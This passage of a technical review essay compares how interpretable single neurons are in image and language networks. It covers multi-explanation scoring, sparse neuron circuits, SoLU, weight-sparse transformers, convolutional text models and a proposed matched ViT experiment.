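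The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. If the marks on negative examples were in random positions, the rule would be right 88.0% of the time. Chen found no clear sign that the language models used the central token as a cue, although only 16 examples per model could have revealed it. Chen also tested whether Jev ranked features differently on text without a position cue, and did not find that the cue had changed the ranking. The finding is a reason to distrust the absolute level of these scores more than their ranking of features from the same test.

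### Neurons with several descriptions

A single explanation fits poorly when a neuron responds to several things, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave each neuron several explanations. GPT-4o described the passages that activated a neuron most, then split those descriptions into single conditions. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, grouped similar conditions, and each group was treated as one meaning. GPT-4o then revised an explanation for each group up to five times, using scores from a model that predicted activations.

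The study covered four layers in each of three language models. In each layer, it used the 200 neurons that were active most often, for a total of about 2,400.

| Model | Layers | Correlation before revision | Correlation after revision | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
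| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

(Each range covers the averages for the four layers.)

These correlations are much higher than those for GPT-2 XL, but they don't show that newer models have cleaner neurons. The study used different neurons and text, used a predictor trained for the task, and gave each neuron several explanations. The revised scores may also be slightly inflated if they come from the same text that guided the revisions.

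The counts of meanings are less informative than they look, because the listed meanings can overlap. One Llama neuron in layer 5 has three: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for institutions or events, and the names of populated places anywhere. All three could describe a single neuron for place names. Another neuron in the same layer has separate meanings for the "#" that begins a Python comment and for the first character of a comment line, which are often the same character.

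The clustering may also be unable to assign a neuron exactly one meaning. By default, HDBSCAN returns either no clusters or at least two. If Liu, Miao and colleagues kept that setting, the averages of 2.2 to 2.5 for Gemma and Qwen are close to the minimum of two for any neuron with clusters. The sample also consists of the most frequently active neurons, which probably respond to a wider range of text than most, so we can't use it to estimate the typical number of meanings per neuron.

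### Small circuits of neurons

The best recent evidence that language-model neurons are useful units comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 to test them.

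The measure m is how much more strongly the model favours the correct verb form over the wrong one. For a circuit C, which is a set of neurons, they calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron fixed at its average activation. To get m(C), they fixed only the neurons outside the circuit. If the full model favours the correct form by 4 points, the model with everything fixed by 0, and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the neurons in the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

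About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests. With the better of two methods for choosing units, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features.

This result is for hidden neurons, measured after the activation function. When Arora and colleagues used a simpler method to choose units, circuits of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of hidden neurons. They suggest that hidden neurons do better because they form a privileged basis. If hidden neurons have a similar advantage in ViTs, studies that scored MLP outputs or residual-stream coordinates could make ViT neurons look much worse than they are.

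Arora and colleagues show that a few neurons account for most of a model's behavior on a narrow task, but this doesn't imply that each neuron has a single meaning or that a person could describe it. A neuron could help with plural subjects and also respond to something unrelated in computer code, which these sentences would never reveal.

They examined this in a smaller case study, using the version of the model trained for conversation. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For every group except "state", changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing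 the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

Rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The neuron's description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. This is strong evidence that some neurons in language models have understandable roles, but the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them for their descriptions. Some of those descriptions are indirect. A neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mostly to Houston.

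### An odd-one-out task for text

People can also judge text without writing explanations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) introduces an odd-one-out task similar to the forced-choice task for images. A judge sees five short passages, four of which activate a unit, and has to find the one that doesn't. Marks show which tokens activate the unit in those four, while the odd passage has marks on random tokens. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

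The researchers did the task themselves for 56 units and were right 65% of the time, or 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of a unit's activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the units and below 30% for one in seven.

The units were SAE features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, so these results don't measure its neurons. But the task would work just as well for MLP neurons, and a language model can replace the human judges. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated at about 0.85 with the human scores across units.

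Paulo and Belrose also built a close counterpart to the MIS. It turns each passage into a vector and checks whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to inactive ones. For most activation levels, it did little better than chance, and its correlation with human scores was only 0.48, probably because the vector describes the whole passage, while the unit may respond to one token. The MIS agrees with people much better on images.

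### Scores without a common scale

These are some of the scores for image and text units:

| Task | Units | Score from guessing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two images | units in nine image networks | 50% | about 80% |
| Find the odd passage | 56 SAE features in SmolLM2 | 20% | 65% |
| Predict activations from one explanation | 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL | correlation of 0 | 0.160 |
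| Predict activations from several explanations | frequently active neurons in three language models | correlation of 0 | 0.39–0.66 |

The scores of 0.160 and 0.80 measure different things, so the difference between them can't be treated as a modality effect. The image score is the proportion of correct answers to an easy question, while a correlation depends on predictions for every token, including the many that activate the neuron only slightly or not at all.

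The same explanation of a neuron can score very differently on two tasks. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "legal", which appears 10 times in 1,000 tokens, and the explanation says that it responds to words about law. A predictor using this explanation marks 100 tokens as active, including all 10 instances of "legal". Its predictions have a correlation of only 0.30 with the neuron's activity, because the neuron doesn't respond to 90 of the marked tokens. But if someone used the same explanation to pick which of two passages activates the neuron, one containing "legal" and one about gardening, they would be right almost every time.

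Adjusting for chance doesn't make the text and image scores comparable. The odd-one-out score of 65% on text is 56% of the way from guessing to perfect, close to the 60% for the image task's score of 80%. But the image task used the extremes of each unit's activations, while the text task averaged over all levels of activation. The units also differed, and one group of judges consisted of the researchers who designed the test. With passages from only the strongest tenth of activations, the text score would be 73% of the way to perfect, higher than the image score.

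In a fairer comparison, people would do the same odd-one-out task for randomly chosen hidden MLP neurons in a ViT and a language model, with examples from the same range of activations. This would remove the differences between tasks, but the results could still differ because pictures are easier to compare than passages.

### Convolutional networks trained on text

The two-by-two comparison also needs convolutional networks trained on text. Convolution works much the same on text as on images, except that a small set of weights slides along a sequence instead of across a picture. The networks researchers have examined are small by the standards of language models.

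Na and colleagues studied text classifiers with four layers and 960 channels in total, and translation models with 15 layers of 1,024 channels each. All the models processed text one character at a time. The study used three classification datasets and four translation datasets.

Some of the channels respond to words with related meanings or uses. In the last encoder layer of a translation model, one channel responds to "what", "who" and "where", and another to "sure", "know" and "aware". A channel in the first layer of a classifier responds to the years 1999, 1969 and 1992. The first layers have fewer channels for phrases than later layers, probably because each channel there covers only a few characters.

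Na and colleagues measured a channel's preference for its fragments as

selectivity = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

where μ₊ is its average activation for text with the fragments and μ₋ is its average for text without them. A high value doesn't require the fragments to be related.

In the last layer of a news classifier, the number of channels matched to a word or phrase correlated with its frequency (0.73) and with its importance for the task (0.49). This fits superposition theory, which predicts that networks devote more capacity to common and important features. But the method takes its candidate words and phrases from real sentences, so common ones also have more chances to match a channel.

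Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, looked for channels that respond to several kinds of phrase. Their networks were even smaller, with a single convolutional layer of 10 or 50 filters (one per channel), each spanning two to four words. The networks classified reviews of films, electronics or businesses as positive or negative.

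A filter's score for a phrase is the sum of a score for each word in its position:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ·fᵢ

Here wᵢ is the vector for the word in position i, and fᵢ is the filter's weight vector for that position. One filter gives "still working perfect" a score of 1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42, mainly because of the last word. "Works as good" also scores well because of its first word, and "still holding strong" because of its second. A single filter can therefore respond to phrases with few words in common.

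Jacovi and colleagues conclude that filters often detect several distinct families of phrases. They also find that looking only at the highest-scoring phrases can hide some of these families, much as looking only at the top images can hide a neuron's other meanings. But all three example phrases praise a product that works. For a network that only has to recognize positive reviews, they may be one feature expressed in different words, so this filter isn't a clear case of polysemanticity.

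The two studies give examples for the missing cell but no score. They show that training on text doesn't prevent individual channels from responding to recognizable pieces of language. This could be because convolution helps, or because these tasks require far fewer features than next-word prediction does. Comparing a convolutional language model with a transformer of the same size trained on the same text would help separate these explanations.

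### Images in a text-trained transformer

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) gave images to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, without changing its weights. They first processed each image with BEIT, an encoder trained only on images. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, then converted BEIT's output for each of 196 patches into a vector that GPT-J could take as input.

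GPT-J can then write captions, and some of its hidden MLP neurons respond to particular things in the images. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses and makes words such as "horses" and "racing" more likely. Across 12 object categories, the image areas where such neurons were most active matched the objects' outlines better than the areas where random neurons in the same layers were most active.

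The linear layer doesn't seem to translate the images into words by itself. The tokens closest to its output vectors described the images no better than tokens for random vectors did. Words related to the image appear only inside GPT-J, and most of the relevant neurons are between layers 5 and 10.

To find these neurons, Schwettmann and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to the first noun in the caption by multiplying its activation (before the nonlinearity) by the gradient of the noun's score. Setting up to 6,400 of the top contributors to zero, about 1.4% of the neurons in GPT-J, reduced the noun's probability by 80% on average. Setting the same number of random neurons from the same layers to zero hardly changed it.

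This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for captions. But the score selects neurons that promote the noun, so a large drop is expected, and removing thousands at once gives little evidence about any single neuron. The study also doesn't show how many neurons are easy to interpret. It classed a neuron as interpretable if at least seven of the ten tokens it promoted most were English words of three or more letters. About half of the high-scoring neurons met this criterion, but a neuron that promotes seven unrelated words would also meet it.

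Image data could make neurons less polysemantic only during training, and GPT-J's neurons had finished training on text before they received any images. Their responses to horses therefore aren't evidence of whether training on images would have made them less polysemantic.

The same setup could instead help test whether images are easier to judge than text. Researchers could take neurons in GPT-J that respond to both, and give people the same odd-one-out task once with images and once with passages. The neurons would be the same in both cases, so a higher score for images couldn't come from cleaner neurons. The score could still depend on which concepts pass through the linear layer, since a picture can activate a neuron for horses more easily than one for the past tense.

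## Experiments that change the network and keep the data

Training two networks on the same data with one property changed tests that property's effect more directly than comparing existing networks, which usually differ in many ways. Researchers have done this with activation functions and sparse weights in language models, and with sparsity and dropout in convolutional networks. These experiments show how much a network's design can change its neurons when the data stay the same, but none of them replaces convolution with attention.

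### An activation function that makes neurons compete

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the GELU in a language model's MLP layers. GELU is close to x times a sigmoid of 1.7x, so each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Their replacement, SoLU, uses a softmax in place of the sigmoid:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax exponentiates every number in the layer's vector x, then divides each result by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, and the shares are about 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.02. Multiplying the inputs by their shares gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the large inputs have reduced the small ones to almost zero.

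SoLU also favours features that use a single neuron. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A network that spreads a feature over many neurons therefore loses most of the signal.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. An extra layer normalization after SoLU removed this penalty. Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so dividing the whole vector by some number beforehand makes no difference. The softmax total is such a number, and it cancels:

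LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The exponential still favours large inputs over small ones in the same vector. But when a vector contains only weak, spread-out activations, layer normalization scales them back up. With this extra layer normalization, SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary transformers at every size tested, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters).

### Blind ratings of text neurons

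Elhage and colleagues rated 60 random neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five model sizes. The raters were some of the researchers, who didn't know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages with the strong activations highlighted. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

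| Size | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The 25-point increase for the four smaller model sizes together has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The 9-point increase for the largest model has a margin of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that people can't recognize in two minutes.

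SoLU probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because a 16-layer model with the extra layer normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two models.

Both kinds of model learned from the same text, and the raters read passages to judge the neurons of both. So neither the text nor the difficulty of judging passages can fully explain why only a third of the ordinary neurons were interpretable. This rules out the strongest version of the data explanation, that text makes most neurons uninterpretable whatever the architecture.

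Neither the image networks nor the language models in the original comparison used SoLU, so results with SoLU don't show that architecture causes the gap between them. An ordinary transformer might still have far more interpretable neurons when trained on images than on text.

The 35% figure can be compared with the 76% of 50 neurons that researchers classed as interpretable in CLIP's RN50-x4, because both come from similar quick inspections. The difference is large, but ratings also vary a lot between judges. One of the three SoLU raters accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%.

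### Features that the ratings could miss

Elhage and colleagues warn that SoLU may make some features readable by hiding others. They suspect that features that line up with a neuron produce large activations, which the raters see, while the rest stay spread over many neurons as small activations. The extra layer normalization enlarges these small activations when no large ones are present.

To look for this second tier, one researcher studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern, using activations from before and after the layer normalization. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalization. He knew which examples were which and tested only one neuron this way, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The suspicion also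 fits the recovery in performance, which came once the model could again use spread-out features.

The researchers later became more pessimistic about the ratings. Raters saw only the strongest activations, and further experiments made the researchers doubt that a neuron with one meaning at high activations usually has one meaning overall. They think the problem is worse when a design pushes large activations to be clean, as SoLU does. The increase from 35% to 60% is therefore much better evidence about strong activations than about the whole neuron. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, instead used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer.

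Some SoLU neurons did pass a second kind of check. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects the next-token scores directly, so its output weights show which tokens it promotes. One neuron responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. It raises the scores of random-looking mixed-case tokens and lowers those of common English words, as expected from its label.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

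In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the connections instead. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations, so these models differ from ordinary ones in both their weights and their activations.

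The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with similar overall performance.

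The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark, then copies the information about whether it is double or single from the second neuron to the end of the string. The researchers then checked these parts on the full range of training text and found that some, but not all, still had exactly one meaning.

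A circuit can be small without having clean neurons, as with the roughly 200 neurons that handle subject-verb agreement in Llama. The researchers mention that random parts of the sparse models seem somewhat interpretable, but this is an impression. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measures interpretability, but for weights instead of neurons. Among nonzero weights with a large effect on performance, up to 20–30% received a description that passed tests on new text, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

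Even if sparse connections help, ordinary convolutions may not, because they aren't sparser than a ViT's MLP layer when measured by inputs per neuron. A convolutional channel takes input from only a few positions, but usually from every channel at those positions. For example, each output channel of a 3×3 convolution over 256 channels has 2,304 inputs, while a hidden neuron in ViT-B/16 has 768, all from one position. Making the weights sparser also reduces the capability of a model of a given size.

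### Sparsity and dropout in image networks

Dreyer and colleagues ran similar experiments on images. They trained four convolutional networks on a small subset of ImageNet (26 categories, by their count) and scored the neurons in the penultimate layer with SemanticLens. In one experiment, they added a penalty on that layer's activations:

loss = classification loss + λ · (1/k⁺) Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and k⁺ is the number of active neurons. The penalty is the average size of the active neurons' activations, so training pushes each activation down, and some reach zero. The table compares networks trained without the penalty and with λ = 80. Scores are percentages, and lower polysemanticity is better.

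| Network | Clarity without penalty | Clarity with penalty | Polysemanticity without penalty | Polysemanticity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 60.2 | 91.5 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 35.6 | 48.0 | 84.8 | 71.8 |

Clarity rose by 9 to 15 points in every network, but polysemanticity fell substantially in only two. Images that activate a neuron can apparently become more alike without the neuron losing its second meaning.

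The table also shows that, without the penalty, VGG-13's clarity was 6 points lower with batch normalization than without it. This agrees with Bau and colleagues' finding that batch normalization reduces the number of concept detectors, although the two versions of VGG-13 hardly differ in polysemanticity.

Dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training, had a smaller effect. Setting 40% of them to zero raised clarity by 5 points in VGG-13 and by 4 in the version with batch normalization, but changed it by at most 1 point in the ResNets. Dropout also made neurons in both VGG networks more redundant, perhaps because the network needs backups for neurons that may be set to zero.

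Another experiment kept the images the same and changed the labels. When the ResNet-50 had to identify the specific category instead of just telling animals from objects, its clarity rose from 29.8 to 44.3, and its polysemanticity rose from 87.1 to 89.2. In the ResNet-34, clarity rose by 7 points and polysemanticity by 6.6. Superposition theory predicts this rise in polysemanticity when a task needs more features. The training task can therefore affect neurons about as much as the sparsity penalty does.

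These effects may not carry over to better networks. The tables of scores don't include accuracy, so a network's neurons could have become clearer because it learned less. Dreyer and colleagues also left out neurons that hardly affected any prediction. If the penalty produced many such neurons, the averages with and without it cover different shares of the layer. All four networks are convolutional, so the experiments can't show whether a ViT would respond the same way.

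### Layer width

Superposition theory also predicts cleaner neurons in wider layers. In their survey of 835 image models, Zimmermann and colleagues compared each layer's average MIS with its width relative to the rest of its network, grouping the layers into five bins by width. The correlation between width and MIS was 0.94 (rank correlation 0.70) for convolutional and linear layers, but only 0.41 (rank correlation 0.50) for batch normalization layers.

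This is a correlation between layers of trained networks, and nobody changed the widths. Averaging the layers into five bins also hides most of the variation and can make the correlation look much stronger than it is for individual layers. With the bins in random order, the rank correlation would still reach 0.70 about 12% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that other properties, such as depth, may vary with width. Convolutional networks usually get wider towards the end, and later layers tend to score higher.

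The wider AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained is more direct evidence that width matters, so a fair test of convolution needs to compare networks of the same width.

### Splitting neurons without changing the output

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) changes a trained network's units without changing what the network computes. Suppose a unit calculates 2a + 3b + c from three inputs, where a is high for dogs, b is high for violins and c is moderately high for both. DUNE might replace it with two subunits, 2a + 0.5c and 3b + 0.5c, which add up to the original value for every image.

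To split a unit, DUNE collects the unit's strongest activations and multiplies each input by its weight to find what caused them. It then groups activations with similar causes and gives each group a subunit. The method needs no retraining and works on linear layers and 1×1 convolutions.

Bağcı and colleagues tested it on the last layer of DINOv2's ViT-B/14. A score for the similarity of each unit's top 100 images rose from 36.2 to 64.9 out of 100, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. They also picked one concept per unit and tested how well it predicted the unit's activations, including weak ones, across all the test images. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.34, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

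This shows that two networks can produce the same output for every image and still get very different interpretability scores, depending on which units someone counts. It isn't evidence about how training shapes neurons.

The original units seem to be MLP outputs, because the layer maps 3,072 inputs to 768 outputs. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about the hidden neurons. DUNE builds its subunits by sorting those hidden neurons into groups, so its success may mean that the hidden neurons separate concepts better than the outputs do.

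### A matched experiment

One could isolate the effect of convolution by starting with a ViT and changing only how patches exchange information. The versions below would all have the same width, depth, MLP layers, GELU, layer normalization and optimizer, and would train on the same images and labels. Each would classify an image from the average of its patch representations, because a convolution has no natural place for a class token.

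| Version | How patches exchange information | What changes from the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | attention over the whole image | – |
| Local ViT | attention within a 7×7 window of patches | distance |
| Shared convolution | fixed weights for each place in the window, shared by all channels in a head | whether the weights depend on the image |
| Channel-wise convolution | separate fixed weights for each channel, as in ConvNeXt | whether the residual stream has a privileged basis |

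If locality makes neurons interpretable, interpretability scores should rise between the first two versions. A rise only at the last step would suggest that the privileged basis is responsible. Comparing ConvNeXt directly with a ViT can't separate the effect of the privileged basis from that of convolution.

The networks could be matched in size or depth, but not both. In a ViT-B, attention uses about 2.4 million weights per block, while separate 7×7 filters for 768 channels use about 38,000, so matching the total number of weights would take about 18 convolutional blocks for every 12 in the ViT. Running the experiment once with equal size and once with equal depth would show whether the choice matters. Accuracy could also differ, and comparing the networks at points in training where they are equally accurate would help control for that.

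People would then judge hidden neurons chosen at random from the same relative depths in each version, with activations measured after the GELU. The test would use less extreme images as well as the top ones, and include a control with uninformative references. If scores vary between neurons as much as they did in the 2023 pilot, about 430 neurons per version would reduce the margin of error for the difference between two versions to 2 points. Each version would also need several training runs, since two runs of the same design may differ.

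The same four versions could work as language models if each position received information only from earlier tokens. Training them on text would provide the missing scores for convolutional text networks and show whether convolution makes as much difference for text as for images.
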